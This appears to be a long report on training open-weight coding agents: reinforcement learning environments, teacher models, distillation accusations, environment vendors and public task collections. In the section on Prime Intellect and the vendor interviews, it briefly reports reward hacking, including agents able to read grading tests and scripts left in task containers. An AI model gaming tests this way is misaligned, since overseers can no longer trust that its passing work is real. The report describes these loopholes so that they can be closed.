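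The DeepSWE model trained on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks. In each round, it made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 512 containers ran at once. A patch received a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of the tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Running several such experiments at once overloaded and crashed Docker, so the team moved the containers to a cluster that added machines as needed.

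Attempts that ran out of time, steps or context didn't count in training. An agent can reach a correct patch by luck and then go on editing unrelated files. Rewarding such an attempt when it ran out of time would reinforce the aimless editing too. Together AI reports that ignoring these attempts prevented or delayed the collapse of training. SWE-Master later gave them partial credit if they had solved the task.

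After 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, or about 100,000 attempts, Qwen3-32B solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over 16 runs. Jain and colleagues' agent had scored 34.4% after imitating Claude on tasks from the same collection. These scores overstate the advantage of reinforcement learning, because Qwen3-32B started at 23% and Jain and colleagues' base model started at 7.0%. Imitation raised the score by 27 points, compared with 19 for reinforcement learning.

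Together AI also noticed habits that no teacher had demonstrated. The agent learned to check edge cases after a fix and to look for the project's existing tests. It used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning at a step where it was diagnosing a bug, but only 100 to 200 when it was scrolling through a file.

The training took six days on 64 H100 processors. At the rate Shen and colleagues paid, about $50 per processor per day, this would cost roughly $19,000, not counting the machines that ran the containers. SERA-32B cost about a tenth as much and scored higher, but it learned from a teacher model.

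Two other experiments by the same team were less successful. In the first, the team trained Qwen3-32B to imitate trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4, with and without reasoning, but none of the four resulting models improved over 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can still help after imitation, as SWE-Master's model gained 3.6 points that way. In the second, the team trained on tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-Gym instead of R2E-Gym, but progress was limited and the model often failed every attempt at a task. Without a teacher, a project needs a model that starts out good enough and environments that suit its current ability.

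By 2026, developers had much stronger open-weight models to start from. Maco-RL started with Qwen3.8-27B, which already solved 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and improved it further by training it on its own attempts. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 improved in the same way on the CodeMidas tasks. For models at this level, a shortage of successful attempts is no longer the obstacle it was for SWE-Gym, although some tasks are still too hard for them to solve even once.

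### The move to open-weight teachers

Most groups with small budgets still use a teacher model, but by 2026 the teacher was usually open-weight. For each of the main projects, the table shows which models produced the trajectories and who or what built the environments.

| Project | Date | Teacher | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Dec 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
| R2E-Gym | Apr 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People, helped by a language model |
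| SWE-smith | Apr 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | An agent, checked by a person |
| SWE-rebench | May 2025 | Qwen3-Coder-480B, in a later release | Qwen2.5-72B |
| SWE-Factory | 2025 | Kimi-K2 | GPT-4.1 mini, in a cost test |
| BugPilot | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 made the bugs in SWE-smith's containers |
| SERA | Jan 2026 | GLM-4.5-Air, GLM-4.6 | Reused SWE-smith's containers |
| SWE-Master | Feb 2026 | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | Reused public collections |
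| Scale-SWE | Feb 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agents; Gemini 3 Pro wrote the problem statements |
| CoderForge | Feb 2026 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Reused public collections |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 2026 | – | Qwen3-Coder-480B, with open-weight judges |
| OpenSWE | Mar 2026 | GLM-4.7 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| SWE-Hero | 2026 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Reused public collections |

Open agents moved away from proprietary models gradually. SWE-Dev used the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 as its teacher in 2025, but BugPilot still relied on Claude late that year, and Scale-SWE used a proprietary model for part of its building work in 2026.

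Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) shows how many training examples an open teacher can supply. The team used 51,201 working tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, all public by mid-2025, instead of building its own environments, and had Qwen3-Coder-480B attempt each one four to eight times. Of the 258,134 trajectories it kept, 155,144 passed their tests, more than 300 times the number of successful trajectories in SWE-Gym.

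On SWE-smith's tasks, the open teacher succeeded on 58.8% of first attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded 36% of the time a year earlier, but on a different selection of the tasks and in a different scaffold. Extra attempts helped most on R2E-Gym, where Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 62.9% of tasks in one attempt and 80.3% within eight.

The trajectories cost about $130,000, or 50 cents per attempt and 84 cents per success. The open-weight teacher wasn't noticeably cheaper per attempt than Claude had been for SWE-smith, though the attempts were longer. At Together AI's prices, nearly four-fifths of the cost came from rereading text the system had already stored, because the agent sends the model the whole trajectory so far at every step. A group with its own processors can avoid the usage fees by running the teacher itself, which it can't do with Claude.

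Together AI introduces the dataset by saying that limited access to long trajectories checked by tests has held back open-weight models. Pan and colleagues had earlier blamed a lack of environments. By early 2026, Together AI could download the environments, and the expensive part was producing enough good attempts in them.

Several projects have trained the same base model, Qwen3-32B, with and without a teacher. The table gives their scores on SWE-bench Verified, as reported by Together AI and by Shen and colleagues.

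| Model | Teacher | Context window (tokens) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-Agent | none | 32,000 | 39.4 |
| DeepSWE | none | 64,000 | 42.2 |
| SERA-32B | GLM-4.6 | 64,000 | 54.2 |
| BugPilot's model | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64,000 | 54.6 |
| CoderForge | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 128,000 | 59.4 |

All three models with teachers scored at least 12 points higher than the two trained by reinforcement learning alone. Context length explains little of the gap, because DeepSWE's score rose only to about 43% with a 128,000-token window. The teachers were also available at different times, and the number of examples varied widely. Still, for a base model of this strength, using a teacher has been the quicker way to get a good agent, and the teacher no longer has to be proprietary.

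An open teacher may even be better than a proprietary one of similar strength. Shen and colleagues rate GLM-4.5-Air at about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but report that it made a substantially better teacher. They consider full reasoning traces, which GLM-4.5-Air provides, essential for good data.

A stronger teacher helps only some students. Shen and colleagues compared two models as teachers, GLM-4.5-Air, which solves 50.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token window, and GLM-4.6, which solves 60.8%. Their 32-billion-parameter student scored 46.6% with the first teacher and 49.5% with the second, while an 8-billion-parameter student scored 31.7% with either. The larger student benefited from the stronger teacher only with large amounts of data, and did equally well with both teachers on small and medium amounts. A group with only a few thousand trajectories may therefore do as well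 with a smaller teacher.

Student models have also come closer to their teachers' scores. SWE-Gym's agent reached 39% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in the same scaffold (20.6% against 53.0%), and SWE-smith's reached 69% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Ludwig and colleagues measured the teacher Qwen3-Coder-480B at 69.6% and their student, SWE-Hero-32B, at 62.2%, or 89% of the teacher's score. As a student approaches its teacher, more trajectories from that teacher improve it less. CoderForge used about twelve times as many successful trajectories as the roughly 13,000 that Fu and colleagues used for OpenSWE, yet its model scored three points lower.

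### Accusations of distillation

Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The makers of proprietary models accept some uses of it and object to others. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and gives the example of a company distilling its own models into cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors using distillation to acquire capabilities faster and more cheaply than they could develop them on their own.

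Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says they broke its terms of service and evaded its restrictions on access from China, where it doesn't sell Claude. According to Anthropic, they bought access from resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed.

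Agent skills were a main target. Anthropic says MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, and that Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks, in which Claude's scores served as the reward for reinforcement learning. In a coding environment, tests provide the reward. For work that tests can't check, a developer without a reliable judge may rely on a proprietary model for both rewards and examples.

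Anthropic bases the accusations on network addresses, payment methods and account details, and says it traced some of these to particular staff. The post describes this evidence but omits the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

More accusations followed. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to make nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). In September, Anthropic extended its list of accused companies to seven, including Xiaomi and Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, according to a brief news summary, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI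 Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot at the end of that month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba hadn't responded at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the whole industry uses distillation and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. His quoted remarks defend distillation, which Anthropic also calls legitimate, but don't address the charge about fake accounts.

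CoderForge's records can be used to roughly convert these volumes into coding-agent trajectories. Its teacher made 15.6 million calls to produce about 258,000 trajectories, or 61 calls each, so the third column below divides the alleged exchanges by 61. This overstates the number of trajectories if many exchanges were single questions, as they probably were in DeepSeek's case.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Equivalent trajectories | Teacher model in open projects |
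|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 2,500 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 56,000 | Kimi-K2 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 210,000 | MiniMax-M2 |
| Alibaba | nearly 29 million | about 480,000 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| Zhipu | – | – | GLM-4.5-Air, GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7 |

If the figures are right, Alibaba could have collected nearly twice as many agent trajectories as CoderForge, and MiniMax about four-fifths as many. DeepSeek's total would be about half the size of SWE-smith's training set, which is too little to explain much of a leading model's coding ability.

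The academic projects that used Claude are in a different position because they named it as their teacher and published their results. Anthropic doesn't discuss such research in its February post, but it says it has tightened checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because distillers often exploited them. Researchers may therefore find it harder to get access, even for work Anthropic doesn't object to.

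### Does an open teacher end the dependence?

An open-weight teacher removes most of a research group's practical dependence on proprietary models. The group can run the teacher on its own machines, read all its reasoning, and repeat an experiment years later with the same weights. The group also doesn't need an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, so it doesn't have to accept their terms of service.

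However, every company that supplied an open-weight teacher in the table of projects has now been accused of distilling Claude. If the accusations are true, a student of GLM-4.7 or Qwen3-Coder-480B may have learned some of Claude's skills indirectly. Anthropic also says that the rapid progress of the companies it accuses depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It doesn't estimate how large that part is, and it has a stake in the claim because it competes with these companies and uses the argument to support export controls on chips.

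The accusations also don't establish that any particular teacher learned from Claude. Anthropic's February post doesn't name any finished model that was produced by distillation. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign that ran from April to June 2026. That campaign can't have influenced the version of Qwen3-Coder-480B used for CoderForge, which Together AI had already published in February. Alibaba could have used Claude's output earlier, but the June accusation isn't evidence that it did.

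A model that first learned from Claude can still improve through its own attempts. Alibaba and Zhipu trained Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 with feedback from tests, and the results for Qwen3.8-27B show that such training can still add almost nine points to a strong open-weight model. If a model improves this way, having learned from Claude doesn't limit how good it can become.

Anthropic's account of MiniMax suggests a more lasting dependence. When Anthropic released a new model during the alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is accurate, MiniMax wanted output from the newest Claude model, not just initial help. A company in that position would fall further behind if it lost access, and the academic groups that learn from its models would eventually fall further behind too.

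*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that a large company can build models without distillation from competitors, but that distillation saves time. This is only one case, and ByteDance has far more money and computing power than most developers of open-weight models.

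To rule out proprietary output altogether, a project would need a teacher with public training data. Shen and colleagues list GLM-4.5-Air, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-32B as models whose data are unpublished. Even DeepSWE, which had no teacher for its repair training, started from Qwen3-32B, which may have been trained on such output.

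## Who holds the large collections of environments, and what is shared?

Alibaba's Qwen team has built 807,693 executable tasks, about 18 times as many as OpenSWE has. It described them in a paper in February 2026 but did not release the tasks. Other companies that publish model weights, such as Zhipu and DeepSeek, have also kept their environments private. Proprietary laboratories disclose even less, and they buy environments from a growing number of vendors. The public collections come mostly from universities, non-profit institutes and a few companies that want others to use their tools.

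### What proprietary laboratories buy

Most public information about this market comes from people who work in it. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment start-ups, leading laboratories and smaller AI developers, nine in calls and nine in writing. They also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. This doesn't show how much Anthropic went on to spend.

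Several interviewees put the usual price of a task between $200 and $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. OpenSWE's environments cost about $20 each to build, so a bought task typically costs ten to a hundred times as much. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks, but laboratories would spend some of that money on replicas of websites and office programs for training agents that use a computer. A simple website replica costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of Slack, the workplace chat program.

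Part of the price covers human work, because experts design many of these tasks and other people check them. Buyers can also pay extra for exclusivity. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell the same tasks to others.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count more than 35 environment vendors. Nearly all have fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Kourabi and Patel say most of the vendors they name keep their environments closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. A vendor with three possible buyers earns more from one exclusive sale at four times the non-exclusive price than from selling to all three.

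The analysts believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors and requires them to build for particular sandbox systems, so that it can use all their environments in the same way. They believe that OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and is hiring its own team to avoid paying the vendors' margins. They also believe that Google DeepMind leaves much of the buying to individual research teams. They present few documents to support these judgements.

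Laboratories can also buy code that public pipelines can't reach. Kourabi and Patel believe that defunct start-ups are finding buyers specifically for their private repositories, which can be turned into environments. A laboratory could mine such a repository's old pull requests, as SWE-rebench does, and insert new bugs into the same installed code, as SWE-smith does. Since the code was never public, a model is less likely to have seen the answers in its earlier training.

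Even buyers with large budgets struggle to get enough good tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of revision. Another said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A third could have earned more if the company had been able to produce more tasks of the required standard. The laboratories' private supply is therefore also limited, mainly by quality control.

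### Is an expensive task worth the money?

Mechanize, one of the vendors, argues that laboratories should pay thousands of dollars per task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published in August, its founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated how much computing a laboratory uses for each reinforcement learning task. They started from $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4 output, reasoning that a developer gives up this revenue when it uses its processors for training instead of serving customers.

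Attempts at difficult tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens in their experience, and they expected 500,000 within a year. Following the training of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, they assumed 64 attempts per task. The cost of one training run is then

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task

A laboratory may use a task in several experiments and models. With five uses, the total is $2,400. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the total for five uses is $480, close to the $500 that Erdil and colleagues thought a task was worth at the time.

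Erdil and colleagues then argue that data and computing are complements, meaning that each is worth little without enough of the other. If a laboratory spends $2,400 on running a task, it makes little sense to save money by using a poor-quality task that costs $100. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely more on full-time experts than on automatic generation or low-paid contractors. Mechanize would benefit from this, and the post ends by advertising jobs for engineers to build such environments.

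The calculation shows how much money a bad task can waste, but not how much a good one should cost. Two inputs may need different budgets even if both are essential. Screening can prevent much of the waste. On the same assumptions, eight trial attempts cost $60, and a laboratory that drops a task after eight identical results avoids the $480 run. Screening won't reveal every faulty test, however, and careful human checking may be worth most for the ones it misses.

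In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had independently suggested that spending on an environment could reasonably approach the cost of training on it. When a commenter linked to Mechanize's argument, Greenblatt agreed with its direction but thought it overstated the average price within a year by perhaps ten times or more. Laboratories train on many smaller tasks, and API prices can easily be three times what the computing costs them. Greenblatt expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of that on computing for reinforcement learning, because companies already know how to buy more processors but can't expand the production of good environments as quickly.

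Applying a threefold markup and a one-to-ten ratio to Mechanize's $2,400 would give a price of about $80. The prices Barber and Denain later heard fall between the two estimates. They also fit Greenblatt's view that companies would pay a lot for some high-quality environments while the typical one stayed much cheaper. This is because the interviews cover tasks that people sell and leave out the thousands a laboratory can mine automatically.

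Greenblatt mainly argued that further improvements in environments would help sustain the pace of progress without necessarily speeding it up, because better environments had probably already contributed to the progress of late 2024 and 2025. This was a reply to people who expected a sudden jump once laboratories replaced their poor environments with good ones.

### Open weights, private environments

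Zhipu, the Chinese company also called Z.ai, describes its environments in some detail in *GLM-5* (2026), its report on a 744-billion-parameter model. Its team collected issues with their pull requests, filtered them with rules and language models, and sorted them into bug fixes, new features, restructuring and other work. The team also added requirements to the problem text where the tests required something specific, which should prevent failures like the `to_bool` one. An agent based on RepoLaunch then installed the projects, much as in SWE-rebench V2.

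Work on GLM-5 produced more than 10,000 executable environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages. SWE-rebench, a public collection, was already larger, with 21,336 tasks published in 2025. GLM-5's training data also included about ten million pairs of issues and pull requests, used as plain text without installing the software. That is up to a thousand pairs for every executable environment.

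The team also made thousands of terminal tasks, in which an agent does work such as system administration or data processing at the command line. In one method, a model proposes variations on a set of real tasks, and agents build and revise those variations. In another, an agent turns a technical web page into a task and corrects it until it passes an automatic check. *GLM-5* points readers to the model's weights and code but doesn't announce a release of the environments.

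Alibaba's collection is much larger and more varied. Chen and colleagues drew their 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. A quarter of the tasks are in Python and more than a fifth are in JavaScript or TypeScript. Another 37,228 are in C and C++, the languages in which installation agents fail most often. The team started a separate virtual machine on Alibaba's own cloud for every build. The team's model for building environments succeeded on 78.4% of its test pull requests, compared with 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A university group could copy the method, but it would have to pay for both the machines and the model.

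Chen and colleagues used the environments to collect 500,000 successful trajectories, about 30 billion tokens, from Qwen3-Coder-480B in five scaffolds. Training on these raised an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.3% to just over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31% to over 46% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Together AI brought Qwen3-32B to 59.4% on Verified with 155,000 successful trajectories from public tasks. The models differ too much for a close comparison, but the private collection didn't produce a clearly better result on Python repairs. Its advantage may be greater in other languages, which have fewer public tasks.

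The private tasks don't appear to be higher quality either. Chen and colleagues built a model to rate task quality, and it scored their collection about as highly as SWE-rebench, which is 38 times smaller. The model's ratings matched human labels only 79% of the time, so the comparison is rough.

Less is known about the other companies. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, and Moonshot's infrastructure can run more than 10,000 environments at once. Moonshot's figure measures computing capacity, not how many different tasks it has. Chen and colleagues place DeepSeek-V3.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash at 10,000 to 100,000 software tasks each, and complain that neither company disclosed the technical details.

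DeepSeek did the same with its next model, V4. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenThoughts-Agent* that DeepSeek released the weights with a paper of more than 50 pages that covers the training data in two paragraphs. Outsiders can run the model, adapt it and use it as a teacher for other models, but they can't repeat the training or find out which tasks improved it.

Some open-weight companies may also buy from the same vendors as the proprietary laboratories. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge, a large American data supplier, sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that its environments did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they cite no contract or customer. *GLM-5* mentions outside annotation companies only for problems in mathematics, science and related subjects, so it confirms that Z.ai uses vendors but not that it buys coding environments from them.

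None of these companies explains why it keeps its environments private. Exclusive contracts would prevent them from publishing some of the environments they buy, but not those they mine from public repositories. A more likely reason for withholding the mined environments is that environments stay useful longer than weights. A newer model can replace published weights within months, while the same environments can help train several later models, including a competitor's.

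### What anyone can download

By July 2026, public collections were large enough for a company to build a service around them. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* presents 23 collections with about 365,000 tasks and 135,000 ready-made Docker images. Prime Intellect sells computing power for training agents, so it benefits when more people train on public environments.

About 137,600 of the tasks in this total are web-research questions, which come with a way to score the answer but no software to install. Another 198,000 are software tasks and 28,600 are terminal tasks, including several benchmarks meant for testing. SWE-smith alone supplies 83,519 of the software tasks, now in several languages. There are therefore about 227,000 executable tasks, and more than a third of them are artificial bugs. SWE-Gym published less than one-ninetieth as many in December 2024.

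Prime Intellect added little to this stock, but it made the tasks easier to use. A training run with a thousand simultaneous attempts needs a thousand containers, and Docker Hub, the usual public store for container images, limits how quickly a user can download them. Prime Intellect avoids this limit by keeping copies of the images next to the machines that run them. A group can instead use its own cluster, as the TMax team did for its collection of terminal tasks. The team estimated that renting sandboxes for one training run of a 9-billion-parameter model would have cost $3,150, not counting the GPUs.

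Every collection came with its own scaffold, image layout and grading script, so a researcher who wanted to combine five of them had to write five sets of connecting code. Prime Intellect's common interface separates the tasks from the scaffold and the machines. Each collection supplies the same few functions, which prepare the repository, save the agent's changes, apply the hidden tests and calculate the reward. The original grading rules stay the same.

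Prime Intellect also closed some loopholes. R2E-Gym's images contained the grading tests in a folder the agent could read, and the images for Multi-SWE, a ByteDance collection in seven languages, contained the grading scripts and the test patch. Prime Intellect now hides such files until the agent has finished. The version of SWE-smith it uses already leaves the failing tests out of the agent's copy of the code, so the agent can't run them to locate the bug. Prime Intellect restores them only for scoring. The agent and the grader still share a container, and Prime Intellect says it has seen reward hacking in its own training runs. It plans to move grading to a separate sandbox.

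Validation affected the task count most. For several collections, Prime Intellect reran the tests with and without the developers' fix in fresh containers, retrying failures up to ten times to distinguish unstable tasks from broken ones. The table shows how many tasks remained in its cleaned versions.

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
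| SWE-Lego (real issues, from Huawei) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Prime Intellect kept 34,554 of these 65,973 tasks (52%) after cleaning. Most of the losses come from SWE-rebench V2, where it removed entire languages whose images were broken throughout, so the losses there don't mean that four in five tasks were individually faulty. Prime Intellect reports no cleaned version of SWE-smith or OpenSWE, the two largest software collections. The headline total also counts SWE-rebench V2 at its full size.

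These checks can't detect a test that rejects a correct solution, because the developers' fix always passes their own tests. Prime Intellect acknowledges this and is developing a model-based judge to catch such tests.

OpenEnv also offers a common interface. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* introduced it as a joint project with Meta's PyTorch team, including a website where developers can share environments in a compatible format. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* announced that a committee of companies, including Nvidia, Prime Intellect, Mercor and Fleet AI, would coordinate it. Microsoft has since joined, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*. Mercor and Fleet AI both sell environments to laboratories. A shared format would let a small group run a vendor's environment and a public one with the same training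 code, but it doesn't oblige these vendors to publish any of their environments.

Two research projects from June 2026 released new training data as well as their methods. OpenThoughts-Agent, a collaboration of more than 20 institutions, published 100,000 trajectories, the pipeline that produced them and the resulting models. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, released 13,565 terminal tasks with the training code and models. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), published by other researchers in August, credits the TMax release as instrumental to its reinforcement learning work.

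### Are environments still scarce?

Ordinary repair tasks are no longer scarce in number. A small group can download more of them than DeepSeek reportedly used for V3.2 and more than Zhipu built for GLM-5, but few groups can afford to run every task they can download.

Tests that reliably recognise a good solution are much harder to find. Ivison and colleagues generated the TMax tasks with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and reviewed them with another proprietary model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The review flagged 76.4% of the tasks for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for revealing the answer in the files the agent starts with. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to repair tasks where possible and dropped the rest. Their final check covered whether the images would build, so it is uncertain how many weak tests remain. Although the tasks are fully public, the project relied on proprietary models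 to make them.

Difficulty varies greatly between public collections. Ivison and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small proprietary model, eight times on 250 tasks from each of several collections. They also sorted the tasks into nine subject areas, such as software engineering and security, and measured how evenly each collection covers them:

balance = exp(H) / N, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

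Here N is the number of areas and pᵢ is the share of tasks in area i. A collection spread evenly over all nine areas scores 1, and one confined to a single area scores 1/9, or about 0.11. The last column shows the score multiplied by nine, which gives an effective number of areas.

| Collection | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight | Average steps | Effective number of areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
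| TMax | 49% | 60% | 31.5 | 9.0 |
| Endless Terminals | 92% | 95% | 15.7 | 4.3 |
| CLI-Gym | 41% | 55% | 43.8 | 2.5 |
| SWE-smith | 54% | 72% | 41.2 | 1.3 |

Endless Terminals, another collection of generated tasks, is too easy for most current models. TMax and CLI-Gym contain many tasks that Gemini 3 Flash never solved, but some may be impossible, since Ivison and colleagues didn't try to filter out such tasks. More of the tasks would be too easy for a stronger model, so a public collection becomes less useful with each new generation of models, even if every container still works.

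The easy tasks trained the model almost as well as harder ones. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on each collection with the same reinforcement learning method. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 29.6% with TMax, 28.4% with Endless Terminals and 27.3% with SWE-smith. The margins of error are around 1.7 points, so the three are close to tied. But training on the easy tasks took up to seven times the minimum number of attempts to fill a batch, because the model solved so many of them every time. This wasted computing, which supports part of Mechanize's argument.

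SWE-smith also improved a model at terminal work despite its lack of variety. Raoof and colleagues tested variety more directly in imitation learning, starting with 10,000 trajectories and trying several ways of adding more. When they only added attempts at the same tasks, results stopped improving somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. They then reworded 997 questions from a cryptocurrency forum into more than 21,000 versions, and the score on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose by 7.7 points over the same range. They concluded that the variety of task descriptions was the bottleneck, but they also changed how often each task appeared, which may explain some of the gain.

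Adding more sources of tasks worked less well. A mixture of the best eight sources scored one to four points higher than the best four on three benchmarks, but the gain wasn't statistically significant on every benchmark. A mixture of 16 did worse than the best four on all three. Variety therefore seems to help when the added tasks are good, but few sources were good. Of the 95 sources that Raoof and colleagues compared, the best raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score to 32% on their SWE-bench Verified sample, while the worst left it at zero.

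A small model may not need realistic tasks either. In eight reinforcement learning experiments, Raoof and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model learned most from programming puzzles that each involve writing a single Python function. It scored 35.7% on the same sample after training on these puzzles, compared with 28.7% after training on R2E-Gym's real repositories and 24.3% with SWE-smith. The puzzles all run in the same environment, so they avoid the installation problem. The researchers tested this only on a small model that had already learned from a teacher model's attempted repairs.

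The shortage is clearest for long tasks that resemble a developer's working day. Barber and Denain's interviewees described a move from repairs with a fixed set of tests to environments that include GitHub, an issue tracker and a code editor. Kourabi and Patel's example combines a browser, an editor and Slack, and a colleague asks for a change halfway through the work. Some TMax tasks run several services together, and Prime Intellect's catalogue includes 50 investigation and design tasks from real projects, intended for testing. RepoFactory's tasks are long, but each gives the agent a complete specification at the start.

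Mining more of GitHub won't supply much of this, because pull requests rarely record the conversations in which a team decided what it wanted. Companies that run coding products can learn about such work from their users, and laboratories with enough money can pay people to recreate it. According to *Own Your Intelligence*, Prime Intellect built 2,500 long enterprise tasks with Nvidia to train one of Nvidia's models. SWE-Gym had about the same number of tasks.

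## How far behind are open-weight coding agents, and is a lack of environments the reason?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading open models with the first publicly available proprietary models to score as high on the Progress Index, a scale the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

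The result depends on the dates used. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, and counting from then gives 52 days. But Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lag in days also does not show how far apart the scores are. Kimi was 14 points ahead of Ergo and 31 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, although both gaps amount to about three months.

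Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a longer lag of about 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's analysis, proprietary models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and their task length doubles every 5.5 months. Together these numbers give

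lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

The task length of open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the gap may not close that smoothly. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis found that the gap moves in cycles. A proprietary laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, such as models that reason at length or work as agents, then competitors work out how to reproduce it and catch up. Open models caught up in about half the time in each new cycle as in the one before, but the next advance can open the gap again.

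Scores on general indices also depend heavily on which tests are included. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests, and Kimi fell to 46 while Opus stayed at 58. Kimi may have lost an advantage from training on public questions, because 60% of the new index relies on private tests or withheld answers. The new index also has more science in it. If its published weights apply directly to the scores, exam questions, physics problems and scientific computing account for about 8.5 of the 12 points between the two models, so the wider gap is weak evidence about coding.

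### Why SWE-bench Verified no longer settles the matter

OpenSWE's 72-billion-parameter model, one of the best open-data agents, scored 66.0% in March 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, the field's usual coding benchmark. That score falls between the 58.2% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in early 2025 and the 74.9% that the best proprietary models had reached by about August of that year. On this benchmark, the model was between seven and thirteen months behind when it appeared. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026).

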